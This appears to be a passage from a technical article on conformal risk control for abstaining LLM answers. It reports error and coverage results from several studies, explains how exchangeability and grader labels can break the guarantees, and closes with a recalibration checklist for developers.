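The same gap appears in Chen and Li's results. They trained Qwen3-8B to finish its solutions within a token limit and scored each answer by its most surprising 10% of tokens. On Omni-MATH, a set of difficult problems, with a limit of 4,000 tokens, the conformal threshold reduced wrong answers from 30.3% to 5.8% of all problems, but it also reduced correct answers from 29.3% to 16.7%. With a limit of 8,000, wrong answers fell from 41.8% to 6.5% and correct answers from 38.8% to 18.0%. At both limits, about a quarter of the remaining answers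 were wrong, compared with about half before.

Chen and Li also replaced the surprisal of the chosen tokens with full token entropy. AUROC clearly improved in only 7 of 36 comparisons, none of them on Omni-MATH. In the best-documented case, on the DAPO problem set, entropy raised the share of problems answered correctly from 39.1% to 43.7%, while wrong answers rose from 5.9% to 6.2%. This gain is useful, but computing entropy requires access to the whole token distribution.

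Conformal risk control keeps the expected rate of wrong answers within the target, but the rate in a particular deployment can exceed it. When Chen and Li calibrated on problems from the same set, the actual rate met the target in 28 of 36 settings. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes a stricter method, COIN, which requires an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers to meet the target, so that the rate itself stays within the target with high probability. Such guarantees are hard to obtain with weak scores. Chen and Li tried to obtain a similar guarantee with a lenient limit of 30% and succeeded in only 3 of 72 settings on Omni-MATH.

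Kotte had similar difficulty, as the best method could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. Token log-loss had an AUROC of about 0.60 on trivia questions and close to 0.5 on several other tasks. Agreement between sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the same trivia questions.

### What breaks the guarantee

Exchangeability fails when new questions differ systematically from the labelled ones. For the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, Chen and Li applied a threshold set on DAPO to Omni-MATH. Wrong answers reached 9.8% and 12.8% of all problems at the two token limits, against a target of 6.5%. A threshold set on Omni-MATH itself kept them to 3.7% and 5.8%. In Kotte's tests, thresholds moved from one dataset to another missed a 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each accepted answer did not fix this. A monitor that also used feedback on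 whether the refused answers were right avoided all violations, but few users would have that information.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) finds that after a moderate change in the mix of questions, a single threshold let individual groups exceed the error limit in 47% of resampled trials. The overall error rate may still look fine, because low error on easy questions offsets high error on hard ones.

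Tokens from the same text are not exchangeable with tokens from a new text, so the unit of calibration should be the document or question. Users can also break exchangeability by rephrasing a refused question until the system answers, because the accepted answers will then include more errors that passed by chance.

A guaranteed limit on the error rate is only as reliable as the labels that mark answers correct or incorrect. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), which studies models that translate questions into database queries, finds that the choice of labels determines the reported risk. If the grader accepts wrong answers, the true error rate can exceed the limit even when every statistical assumption holds.

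### Checks after a change of model, prompt or subject

A new model or prompt changes the scores themselves, and a new subject can change the error rate at a given score. In each case, a developer should repeat these checks:

1. **Coverage at the old threshold.** This needs no labels. If a threshold that used to accept 20% of answers now accepts 45%, the scores have shifted and the old error rates no longer apply. Unchanged coverage proves little, because the model may be wrong more often at the same entropy.
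2. **The overall error rate.** Label a random sample of new answers and put the error rate into Kotte's formula. If the minimum abstention is already unacceptable, no choice of score or threshold will help.
3. **The ranking.** Draw a new risk–coverage curve. If the score still ranks errors well, refitting the temperature and the mapping may be enough. If it doesn't, the developer needs a different signal.
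4. **Errors among accepted answers.** Refit the threshold, then label a separate sample of answers that pass it. If the first 59 are all right, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. Any error means that more labels are needed.
5. **Separate groups.** Repeat the previous check for each important subject, language and range of answer lengths, since an average can hide a group with many errors.
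6. **The most confident mistakes.** Read the wrong answers with the lowest scores. If they share a topic or type of question, the system can refuse that type outright or send it to a person, which no entropy threshold would do.
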